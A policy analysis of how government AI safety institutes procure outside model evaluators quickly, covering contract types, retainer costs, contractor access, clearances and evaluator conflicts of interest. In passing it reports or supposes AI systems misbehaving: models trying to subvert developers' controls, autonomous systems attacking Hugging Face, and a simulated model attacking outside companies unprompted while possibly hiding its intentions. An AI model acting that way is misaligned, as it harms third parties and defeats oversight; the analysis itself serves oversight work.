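DSIT (2025) described the Smarter Society contract as administering a fund for buying evaluations from outside groups. The notice has no title that identifies the fund, but Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* has the same description, value and supplier, which is enough to conclude that both refer to the same contract.

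This was the largest of the four contracts and also the quickest to be awarded, so a high price doesn't have to mean a slow award. But in those 12 days AISI hired only Smarter Society, to administer the fund. Smarter Society still had to help find people to write the evaluations, and they had to agree terms before they could begin.

The other two contracts fall in between. DSIT hired Capgemini, a large consultancy, to help AISI contract a series of partners to develop evaluations (DSIT, 2025). AISI asked for "flexibility and pace", but the award took 37 days. For the RAND Europe contract, DSIT chose the winner in 14 days, and the 17 days before work began included Christmas and New Year (DSIT, 2026).

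Most of the delay in these cases came in the 12 to 37 days between the bidding deadline and the award, when officials were reading bids and getting approval. Two of the contracts then started on the day of the award, which suggests that the final paperwork can be very quick. A framework that assigned work by rotation would remove the bidding and evaluation.

None of the four was for testing a particular unreleased model, and AISI may have been in no hurry with some of them, so they are better evidence of how long an ordinary purchase takes than of how fast AISI could buy. But the ten-day minimum applies however urgent the job is. If AISI started a competition on the day it received a model and matched its quickest known call-off, work would begin on day 22 of a 30-day access window.

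AISI may have placed faster orders that aren't yet public. It published the Smarter Society notice on October 9, 2025, almost a year after the work began and more than six months after the contract ended.

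## Paying an evaluator to stay available

Most umbrella agreements give a supplier a place on a list but don't reserve anyone's time. An institute can pay separately to reserve a team's time, for example with a monthly fee. On plausible assumptions, keeping a team of four on call would cost CAISI about 1% of its budget. Neither CAISI nor AISI is publicly known to pay for this. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has come closest, with three-year contracts that include evaluations on demand.

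### What a place on the list is worth

NIST doesn't promise its five chemical and biological specialists any work, and most UK frameworks don't promise any either, so suppliers will sensibly put their staff on jobs that pay. The institute can then get a supplier's virologist on the day a model arrives only if one happens to be free. Even a firm with an IDIQ contract can send whoever is available unless the contract names the people.

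Governments also tend to want the same people at the same time. SecureBio has an agreement with NIST and now also works for the European AI Office in a consortium with SaferAI, which AISI has hired once. When a developer releases a major model, officials in Washington and Brussels may both call SecureBio's biologists that week, and the developer may want outside testers too.

Paperwork and a shortage of available staff can each delay testing. Some of the arrangements below address only one of these problems.

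### Five arrangements

The institute owes a guaranteed minimum even if no model arrives. That doesn't make the supplier quick, because the supplier earns the same money from routine work with no deadline. If the $50,000 that NIST committed with CAPSS was the minimum, it would buy fewer than four person-months at Analygence's rate, under a five-year contract. The institute can write a response time into the ordering clause, but a supplier that expects so little work may not accept a strict one.

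A monthly availability fee, or retainer, pays for readiness directly. The contractor promises, for example, that four named people will start within two working days of a call, and it collects the fee whether or not a call comes. If it misses the deadline, the institute can withhold some of the fee. The fee can be well below the four people's full price because they can do other work between calls, as long as the contractor can interrupt it.

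The institute can do the paperwork in advance by placing and funding a standing order that leaves the name of the model blank. It then starts the work with a short written instruction. If it pays by the hour and no model arrives, it pays nothing, although it can't use the money for anything else while the order is open. A contractor that earns nothing while it waits has little reason to agree to start within a day or two, so a standing order works best with an availability fee.

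An institute that already has a contractor's team working for it can add a surge option to the contract, which sets the price of bringing in extra people for a short time. The institute pays for the regular team either way, but normally pays for the option only if it uses it. The notice period depends on how fast the contractor can move people from other jobs. A consultancy as large as Deloitte can probably do this within a week or two, while a group with six biologists may have no one free to reassign.

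The most expensive arrangement is a multi-year partner contract, under which the institute pays for a team all year. The team builds tests between releases and switches to a new model when one arrives. If no model arrives, the institute still pays the full price, but the team builds more tests. The institute can ask for a same-day start, as long as the contract covers running tests as well as building them.

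Whichever arrangement an institute chooses, it has to define the response time carefully. A 2026 Council of Europe framework contract for consultancy requires the provider to sign and return each order within two working days. That speeds up the paperwork, but a provider could sign on time and still not start work for three weeks. A testing institute would do better to specify how soon named people must be working on the model and how many requests for testing the fee covers each year.

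### A cost example

Suppose CAISI expects to test four models a year and wants four specialists to spend ten working days on each. If each specialist costs $13,400 a month, as Analygence's staff did, the daily rate is $670, assuming 20 working days a month. One test then costs $26,800, and four cost $107,200.

The other figures are assumptions, because evaluators don't publish retainer prices. The guaranteed minimum is $50,000 for the year. The availability fee is 15% of the team's full price. Under the surge option, one specialist works for CAISI all year and three more join for each test at a 25% premium.

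| Arrangement | Cost if no model arrives | Cost if four arrive | Response time CAISI could realistically demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on a list | $0 | $107,200 | None |
| Guaranteed minimum | $50,000 | $107,200 | Whatever the ordering clause sets, often none |
| Standing order alone | $0, with $107,200 set aside | $107,200 | One or two days, if people are free |
| Standing order with availability fee | $96,480 | $203,680 | Two working days |
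| Surge option | $160,800 | $261,300 | One person at once, the others in a week or two |
| Partner contract | $643,200 | $643,200 | Same day |

The availability fee adds $24,120 to the price of each test, which nearly doubles it. Whether the fee is worth paying depends on how likely the evaluator is to be busy. A 30-day window has about 21 working days, so a ten-day test has to start by the twelfth working day. If CAISI thinks there is a one-in-three chance that nobody suitable would be free by then, the fee is worth paying if CAISI values a finished test at more than about $72,000. That is less than three times the cost of the test itself, and a test that finds a serious biological danger before release is surely worth more.

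The result depends heavily on the 15% rate. A small group that would have to turn away other clients might ask for 40%, or $257,280 a year. CAISI could reduce the cost by paying the fee only in months when it expects a model to test. Four months at 15% would cost $32,160. To do this, CAISI would need some warning of developers' plans, and the contractor would probably charge more per month for a retainer that CAISI can suspend.

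The partner contract buys 48 person-months, of which the four tests use only eight. If CAISI needed the other 40 for building tests anyway, buying them separately would cost $536,000, for a total of $739,680 with the retainer and the four tests. The partner contract would then save CAISI the whole availability fee. If CAISI had nothing for the team to build, the partner contract would cost more than three times as much as the retainer with its tests.

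### AISI's penetration tests

AISI has bought one on-call service, though not for testing AI models. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) is the award notice for a £150,000 contract with Arcanum Information Security, a small or medium-sized company. AISI wanted a partner to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system, "on an ad hoc basis" for up to 20 applications a year. The applications were most likely AISI's own software, because an ITHC (IT health check) is a security check that British public bodies commission on their own systems.

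"Draw down" means that the buyer takes units of work from the contract as it needs them. The same arrangement could suit model testing. AISI could agree a price for up to six tests a year and order each one without a competition when a model arrived.

However, 20 was the maximum number of tests. DSIT's notice doesn't give a minimum, a response time or the length of the contract. If the contract lasted one year and AISI used all 20 tests, each cost £7,500. If AISI used none, it may have owed Arcanum nothing, and Arcanum would then have had no more reason to keep a tester free than a firm on a list does.

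DSIT received 14 bids and chose on price alone. That is reasonable for a service that follows an established government standard, as this one did. No comparable standard exists for testing whether a new model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry, and an institute that chose a tester on price could easily hire someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### The Rethink Priorities contract

AISI's £5 million contract for cyber and autonomy research looks more like a partner contract. It went to Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research organization better known for work on charitable priorities and animal welfare. Of the 18 bidders, 13 were small or medium-sized. DSIT scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on "social value", the wider public benefit of a contract.

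DSIT gave an initial estimate of £2.5 million as well as the £5 million total, and didn't explain the difference. It may have left room for more work later, although it recorded no options in the contract. At about £10,000 per person per month, roughly what NIST paid Analygence, £2.5 million would pay for 20 people for a year.

A team of that size could switch to a new model at short notice. AISI asked for "research and evaluations" to support decisions about AI security, which is broad enough to include testing an unreleased model. But nothing public indicates that Rethink Priorities has to drop other work when a model arrives, or how quickly. Speed wasn't a separate award criterion either, though DSIT could have considered it under quality. AISI may well get fast help from this contract because the team is already in place, but it doesn't appear to have paid for a specific response time.

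### NIST's request for quick hosting

NIST asked for a response time in 2026, but for computing rather than evaluation. On February 24 it published a market-research notice, *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), because it was looking for a company to run open-weight models for CAISI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. NIST wanted new models running "within the first few business days" after release.

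CAISI also wanted the company to be able to expand capacity quickly, so that CAISI would not have to reserve all of it in advance. CAISI would then have capacity at short notice without paying a retainer, at a price in line with the rest of the industry.

That is realistic for a hosting company. Many customers want the same new open-weight model in the same week, so the company would probably set it up anyway, and it can serve them all from one pool of computers. CAISI also requires a checklist to confirm that each model is working correctly. This adds some work, but a company can write it once.

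A toxicologist who is grading answers for the AI Office can't grade answers for CAISI the same afternoon. An evaluator could come closer to the hosting model by selling an automated test that it runs for many clients, but when a test needs expert judgment, somebody has to pay to keep the experts available.

The hosting service would let CAISI publish findings on an open-weight model sooner, while people are still deciding whether to use it. It would not help CAISI with an access window, because a model that is available for download has already been released. NIST gave companies 14 days to reply and expected to make an award by the end of June, so it allowed about four months to set up a service that responds in days.

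### The European AI Office's tender

The AI Office bought outside evaluation on a larger scale, including work on demand. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model. In April 2025 the Office announced that it would hire contractors to help with this work. The tender was worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the budget for each lot.

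| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offense | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

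The total had risen slightly by the formal call on July 10, for which a procurement listing, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), shows an estimated value of €9.33 million. Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and that bids were due at 16:00 on August 25, which gave bidders 46 days.

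Contractors do similar work on each of the first five lots in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. They hold workshops on how each kind of harm could happen, set thresholds for concern, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They also build private tests for the Commission, adapt public ones, and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. The remaining task, "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations", is the closest to a retainer and can include red-teaming and uplift studies.

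Lot 1 went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research group. FAR.AI announced the result on February 2, 2026, 161 days after bids closed. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modeling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats, and Equistamp for building evaluations. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4.

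Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organization TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The first meeting with the AI Office was in January 2026, and the work will continue until the end of 2028. Setting up the contract therefore took six to seven months from the formal call, or about nine from the first announcement.

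SamuelK, who works for a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually go to the same consultancies because they know the paperwork. The post advised organizations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner. Specialists won Lot 1 this way, and because they bid as a consortium, the AI Office doesn't have to negotiate with six organizations separately when it needs a test.

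#### Framework or direct contract

The Commission's notice doesn't specify whether the lots are framework contracts or direct contracts, and it gives no response time for the on-demand evaluations. Those terms would be in the specifications and the contracts. The type of contract affects speed. Under a framework contract, the AI Office would have to agree a separate order for each evaluation. Under a direct contract, the evaluations would already be part of the job, so an official could just ask for one, up to the amount the contract allows.

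The contractors' descriptions fit a direct contract slightly better. FAR.AI and Technopolis Group both describe a continuous program of about three years, with Technopolis carrying out ad hoc evaluations "as required". But a framework contract with one large initial order would look much the same from outside.

Other European contracts show what the AI Office could have asked for. The European Commission's *Services for EU's external action 2023* was a framework contract meant to "mobilise rapidly" compared with a standard tender. The European Central Bank (2026) ranks the contractors on its framework agreements and normally awards orders by rank in 11 of 12 lots. If the AI Office had two ranked contractors for biological risks, it could turn to the second when the first was busy.

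#### How much on-demand work the money buys

Lot 1's €1.8 million comes to €50,000 a month over three years. That pays for a little more than four full-time people across six organizations, at about €11,500 per person per month, which is again close to Analygence's rate. They also have to run the workshops, build the tests and write the briefings. SecureBio, one of the six, plans to supply existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, develop new ones, and measure how human experts score on them for comparison.

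This small partner contract can't leave much for urgent evaluations. The remainder would cover a few weeks of expert red-teaming each year, but probably not a large uplift study unless the AI Office gave up some of the other work.

The agency may not need to use the contract in a hurry. Its powers to evaluate models don't depend on a developer offering a few weeks of access before release, so it can test a model that is already on the market. A fast response would matter most if users discovered that a released model was dangerous and officials had to decide whether to restrict it.

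### Research centers with standing contracts

The United States already pays some outside experts year-round at its federally funded research and development centers. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed using these centers to check the NSA's work on frontier models. Liu named four candidates, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE center for national security, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing.

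Liu's argument is mainly about independence. The centers' agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, as they do when the government authorizes cloud services. The restriction should also make a center less likely than a commercial evaluator to be busy with a developer's job in the week a model arrives.

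But its staff are presumably busy with their sponsor's projects, and the Defense Department would have to decide which project loses people when a model needs testing. To get a response within days, the department would have to fund a small team at one center for this purpose, which amounts to a partner contract. Four people at Analygence's rate would cost $643,200 a year, and researchers with clearances and access to secure facilities may cost more, but the total would still be small for the Pentagon.

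The proposal also leaves open how much the centers would do inside the access window. Liu describes them in one passage as assessing the government's evaluation standards and in another as assessing developers' models. They could review the NSA's benchmarks at any time of year without delaying tests, but checking each model's result would use some of the 30 days.

The centers seem a good source of cybersecurity testers for the NSA but would help CAISI less. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it would probably need the Pentagon's cooperation to use these contracts. The hardest gap for it to fill is in chemistry and biology, but Liu chose the centers for their work on AI and cybersecurity.

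### Retainers or permanent staff

An institute could avoid most of these arrangements by employing the experts. An employee can start the morning a model arrives, without an order, and already knows the institute's tools and how earlier models behaved. A retained expert may not have worked with the institute for months, and the contractor may have reassigned them. These are good reasons to name people in the contract and to pay for a practice run on an older model once or twice a year.

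However, governments often can't employ these experts. None of CAISI's teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that national authorities lacked both money and "real experts" because technology companies pay better. The EU's AI Office competes for the same people. A retainer avoids part of this problem because an expert can keep a better-paid job elsewhere and work for the government a few weeks a year, but it doesn't solve the shortage of money.

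Whether a retainer is cheaper than an employee depends on how many days a year the institute needs the specialist. At the rates in the example, a retained specialist costs $24,120 a year plus $670 for each day of work. If an employee costs a quarter less than a full-time contractor, or $120,600 a year, the retainer is cheaper for fewer than 144 days of work a year. If CAISI needed a toxicologist for ten days on each of four models in a year, the retainer would cost $50,920, less than half the cost of an employee.

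A cybersecurity engineer who builds practice networks, runs every new model on them and reads the results will easily pass 144 days. An institute should employ that person if it can. It also needs staff who understand the tests well enough to direct contractors and notice bad work, and it can't sensibly put them on a retainer. The EU AI Office (2026) is using both approaches, and was recruiting contract agents, who are fixed-term employees, while its contractors were starting work.

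For chemistry and biology, a retainer is the better choice for CAISI. CAISI needs several different specialists for a few weeks a year each, and it doesn't have enough toxicology or virology work to employ any of them full time. The pool it set up in 2025 already includes suitable organizations. NIST can't promise work under a basic ordering agreement, so it would have to buy their availability through a separate order or contract.

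## What can stop an order once the agreement exists

An institute can have a signed agreement, a funded order and a contractor with free staff, and still be unable to start testing. The developer may not have agreed to show its model to anyone outside government, or the contractor may already work with that developer. The test may fall outside the agreement's scope, or the agreement may have expired or reached its ceiling. An institute can clear most of these obstacles months ahead. Conflicts of interest are the hardest to clear, because several of the best-known evaluators now work inside the companies whose models a government would ask them to test.

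### Permission for contractors to see the model

When a developer gives a government access to a model, that access may not extend to the government's contractors. In Executive Order 14409, Trump asked for terms under which "the Federal Government" gets access, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The text in the Federal Register doesn't mention contractors. The NSA could argue that a contractor under its supervision acts for the government, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that disagreed could withhold the model.

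CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and a spokesperson said its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI had updated memoranda of understanding (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI doesn't appear to have published these documents, so outsiders can't tell whether they give contractors access. AISI also needs the companies' consent for access, and it doesn't appear to have published any terms for contractors.

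Developers have reasons to be careful about contractors. They give CAISI some models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and a contractor's employee could ask such a model for help that the public version would refuse. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act, but the act generally doesn't cover contractors' staff. So a developer would probably want each contractor to sign a nondisclosure agreement with it directly.

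An outside evaluator also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, though an evaluator that has disclosed none isn't necessarily safer. In March, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

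Developers closely control the conditions when they bring in outside evaluators themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Transluce's staff will use on-site devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce announced the agreement on November 13, 2026, and its access starts in early December, at least 18 days later. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with screening, but if a developer took 18 days to vet a government's contractor, only 12 days of a 30-day window would remain.

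An institute should therefore settle contractor access when it negotiates with the developer, well before placing an order. For example, CAISI could send every developer the names of twelve experts in January, with signed nondisclosure agreements, and allow a month for objections based on security or conflicts of interest. If a developer objected to two of them, CAISI would still have ten people who could start when a model arrived in June. The grounds for objection should be limited because a developer that could reject anyone could keep out the evaluators most likely to find problems.

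If a developer refuses to let contractors handle its model, they can still write tests for CAISI's own staff to run. They may also be able to run tests without handling the model. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software lets people analyze data without seeing or copying it (Collins 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). With such a system, a contractor could send test problems to a computer that holds the model and get back only the scores. This would suit automated tests, but a toxicologist judging unfamiliar answers would need to read them, so the developer would still have to trust someone with the answers.

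### Security clearances

Cybersecurity tests may also require clearances. Under the executive order, the government's process for measuring models' cyber capabilities is classified, and CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, according to The Decoder.

A US company needs a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it for a facility clearance, and officials then examine its ownership, managers and security. Staff who handle classified material also need personal clearances, which normally require US citizenship. That could exclude many people at an evaluator such as Apollo Research, which started in London. British vetting also needs a sponsor. In both countries clearance can take months, so an institute that starts the process when a model arrives will almost certainly miss the testing period.

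CAISI could sponsor a few contractors for clearances when it sets up an umbrella agreement, and state the required clearance level in the agreement so that firms know which staff to offer. It could also keep the classified part of the work small. A contractor without a clearance could run a new model on a practice network and report how far the model got, and cleared officials could then compare the result with the classified threshold. This works only if the test doesn't reveal the threshold.

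### Conflict-of-interest rules

US contracting officers must look for organizational conflicts of interest before they award work, and avoid or reduce any significant ones. A firm that writes the specification for a job shouldn't then compete for that job, because it could write the specification to suit itself. A firm also shouldn't win a contract with the help of non-public information it got from another government contract. The conflict most relevant to model testing is "impaired objectivity", in which a firm's other business could bias its advice to the government.

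A firm can often deal with an information conflict by separating the affected staff from the rest. GAO doesn't accept such a barrier as a cure for impaired objectivity, because the whole firm has an interest in keeping its client happy. The agency usually has to give the affected task to someone else. A senior official can also waive the conflict in writing if that serves the government's interest, but the developer or its critics could then easily attack the test result the institute relies on.

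The British rules have a narrower focus. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a department must identify conflicts of interest among ministers and others who influence a purchase, including outside advisers. It must prepare a conflicts assessment before it advertises a contract and keep the assessment under review. If a conflict gives a bidder an unfair advantage that can't be removed, the department must exclude that bidder. The older regulations that govern AISI's purchases through RM6200 also focus on the people running the purchase.

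The Act's conflict rules would clearly apply if METR advised AISI on which suppliers to put on a framework and then applied to join it. They probably wouldn't apply if AISI hired METR to test an Anthropic model while METR had staff at Anthropic, because METR would be judging a model, with no influence over a purchase. In that case, AISI would have to protect itself through the contract, by requiring suppliers to disclose their work for developers and letting officials pass over a supplier for a particular job.

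### Evaluators who work with developers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had brought METR staff into its offices. Six people have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

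Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first published assessment under this access, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models. It is harder to say whether METR depends on Anthropic operationally, since it can't do this work without access that Anthropic controls.

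SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence test for a financial auditor. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Procurement rules are less strict than auditing rules. The federal rules on personal conflicts among contractors' staff mainly cover people who help agencies with purchasing, so these ties wouldn't normally bar METR from a testing order. CAISI should still ask about them, because critics of the test results will raise them.

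A month later, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on one of them.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Concern if a government ordered a test of an OpenAI model |
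|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | It helped OpenAI stress-test its training methods, so it could be judging the results of joint work |
| METR | Looking for misbehavior that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards good results | It also works inside Anthropic, a direct competitor |
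| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, without payment | It hopes for broader access in 2027, which OpenAI controls |
| Goodfire | Analyzing models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them | Its work serves OpenAI's product development |

Goodfire has the most obvious conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence, but a contracting officer would struggle to justify hiring it to judge an OpenAI model. Transluce should be much easier to approve, since OpenAI provides it with computing and working space but no money. Transluce does hope to return next year, and CAISI should consider that interest.

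SecureBio holds one of the five basic ordering agreements in CAISI's chemical and biological pool, and Anthropic also names it as one of its evaluators. If Anthropic pays SecureBio, CAISI may have to send a test of an Anthropic model to one of the other four holders. The large consultancies on the supplier lists aren't a simple alternative, because many consultancies earn money installing developers' products for clients. AISI planned to exclude from its framework companies that deploy or integrate AI products. It gave a different reason, but the exclusion would have removed many such conflicts.

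An institute could ask suppliers to list their ties to each developer when they join, update the list every quarter, and ensure that at least two suppliers are eligible to test each developer's models. CAISI might then use Transluce for an Anthropic model and SecureBio for an OpenAI one. This doesn't work for METR, which works inside both companies. Anthropic also may not want people who have just left OpenAI's offices to examine its unreleased model. OpenAI's protocol includes cool-off periods as well as conflict disclosures, but an institute that set long cool-off periods of its own could quickly run out of evaluators.

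Ties like these will probably become more common, because Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. If an institute refused everyone who worked with a developer, it would increasingly have to rely on general contractors with little experience of frontier models.

### Whether existing access is an advantage

Evaluators with ties to a developer can reply that those ties make them more useful, because they already have access, know the developer's systems, and have some staff the developer has vetted. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of early model versions going back to GPT-4, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete.

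Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues that testing only the final version of a model misses too much. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of the final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend on the developer's monitoring as much as on the model. An evaluator who has seen the training records and knows which behavior the monitors miss would have an advantage over a contractor who first sees the model when the order starts.

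Apollo Research does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing holds whoever makes it. The argument supports using evaluators who know the developer well, but it doesn't settle who should judge the model for a government. The evaluator's existing access also comes with conditions. OpenAI's agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, and Mowshowitz quotes the relevant terms in full. If confidentiality terms also prevent an evaluator from telling CAISI what it knows, CAISI gains little from that knowledge.

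Evaluators' access can also be narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR held interviews and saw internal data at Anthropic, but that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

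Terms also change from one job to the next. Five days after the October announcement, METR published a lighter review of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto that review's publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions. A contracting officer therefore needs to read each evaluator's current agreement rather than assume it matches the last one.

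If the developer agrees, CAISI could ask an evaluator embedded there where to look in a routine test, and order the test from a supplier with no ties to the developer. This keeps most of the benefit without relying on the embedded evaluator's verdict. A government could also pay for the embedded work. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, which would cost roughly $85,000 at the rate NIST paid Analygence. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

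### A test that nobody foresaw

An order has to fit the work described in the umbrella agreement. CAPSS covers cybersecurity broadly, so NIST's 2025 order for tests of AI models' hacking abilities fit easily, even though none of the mock orders in the original competition involved AI testing.

Suppose that in 2027 a new model seems to attack outside companies through the software they rely on, although nobody asked it to, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. CAISI wants a CAPSS contractor to test for this. GAO would compare the order's type of work, cost and length with those of the original contract, and ask whether firms considering a bid in 2023 could reasonably have expected such an order. The order would probably be within scope. The contractor would set up simulated software systems and watch for attacks on them, which is recognizable cybersecurity work, and one of NIST's mock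 orders dealt with supply chains.

Now suppose CAISI also wants to know why the model does this, and asks for researchers to study the model's training records for signs that it hides its intentions. The contractor would then be researching how models acquire goals. Groups that specialize in this had no reason to follow a cybersecurity competition in 2023, and nonprofits such as METR couldn't have bid. This order would probably be out of scope, and using related technology isn't enough to bring it within scope. In 2004, GAO upheld a protest against a plan to buy electronic passport covers under contracts for smart identity cards.

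A scope mistake is expensive because it lets other firms protest even a small task order to GAO.

NIST could avoid much of this by writing an agreement just for model testing. It could ask for "evaluation of AI models for capabilities or behavior that could endanger public safety or national security", list the fields it already knows about, and warn bidders that orders may cover risks discovered later. It should also list the kinds of experts it might need, since a fixed list of staff can hinder orders, as the Defense Department's testing agreement shows. AISI's planned framework covered autonomous systems as well as persuasion and deception, so both halves of the example would have had a good chance of falling within its scope.

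A US agency must describe the work well enough for firms to decide whether to bid. An agreement for "any services related to AI" would cover both a chatbot for NIST's website and a toxicology test, so bidders couldn't sensibly price it. Vague wording also protects an order less than it seems to, because GAO considers what bidders would have expected as well as the literal words. In Britain, a department normally needs a new competition to materially change the scope of a framework's services.

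If a small test is clearly outside the agreement's scope, CAISI can buy it separately under simplified procedures. That would take some days, but probably fewer than a dispute over scope.

### Suppliers, ceilings and end dates

A testing agreement can go out of date faster than most agreements, because new evaluators appear and existing ones change owners or take jobs with developers. The three US agreements most relevant to CAISI differ widely in how much room they have left.

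| Agreement | Latest date for new orders | Money left under the ceiling | How a new specialist could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPSS | November 2028 | About $111 million in late 2025 | As a subcontractor |
| Chemical and biological pool | August 2030, if NIST uses every extension | About $2.7 million after the one known order, if the five holders share the ceiling | By competing for an order that NIST opens to outsiders |
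| Defense Department testing agreement | January 26, 2027, unless renewed | Up to $249 million | As a subcontractor, or directly if the department reopens the list |

A US agency has to compare new suppliers' bids before it can order from them, even if the contract has an on-ramp that lets suppliers join after it starts. The agency should therefore admit suppliers on a fixed date each year. CAPSS runs for exactly five years, and under the new federal rules on-ramps are expected only in longer contracts, so even a new contract of the same length could leave newcomers out until it ended.

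A British department can let another company take over a supplier's place on a framework after a corporate restructuring, but it can't add a new evaluator whenever it wants. To use one, it has to wait for an open framework to reopen or buy through a list such as RM6200.

Existing suppliers can also become ineligible. A small business bought by a larger company may lose the right to new orders reserved for small businesses. NIST gave Tharros, formerly Analygence, another order after the company took outside investment, so the investment evidently didn't disqualify it. An institute that depends on two or three small firms should check their small-business status after any of them is sold, and confirm at least once a year that their government registrations are active.

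If an order would take an indefinite-delivery contract above its maximum, the contractor can refuse it and other firms can protest. To raise the maximum, the agency usually has to justify in writing why it isn't holding a new competition. It can avoid this by including an optional increase in the original competition, so that every bidder knows about it.

The British rules are similar. A department can raise a framework's value if the original notice and the contract clearly provided for the increase. It can also increase the value by up to 50% in circumstances it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. For a £19.5 million framework like the one AISI planned, the limit would be £9.75 million. But a busy year of model releases is easy to foresee, so AISI would be safer with a written option, such as an extra £3 million if it has to test more than six models in a year.

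Work can often continue after an agreement closes to new orders. The standard US indefinite-delivery clause sets a separate date after which the contractor no longer has to perform, and a British call-off can outlast its framework. An institute facing a gap between two agreements could therefore place a standing order in the last weeks of the old one. The order would have to meet a real need and name tests that the old agreement covers.

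### Money on the day of the order

A US official who commits money that Congress hasn't provided breaks the Antideficiency Act, even when a new model has arrived for testing. Deliberate violations carry criminal penalties. Trump's executive order on testing didn't supply any money, and its text in the Federal Register makes it "subject to the availability of appropriations".

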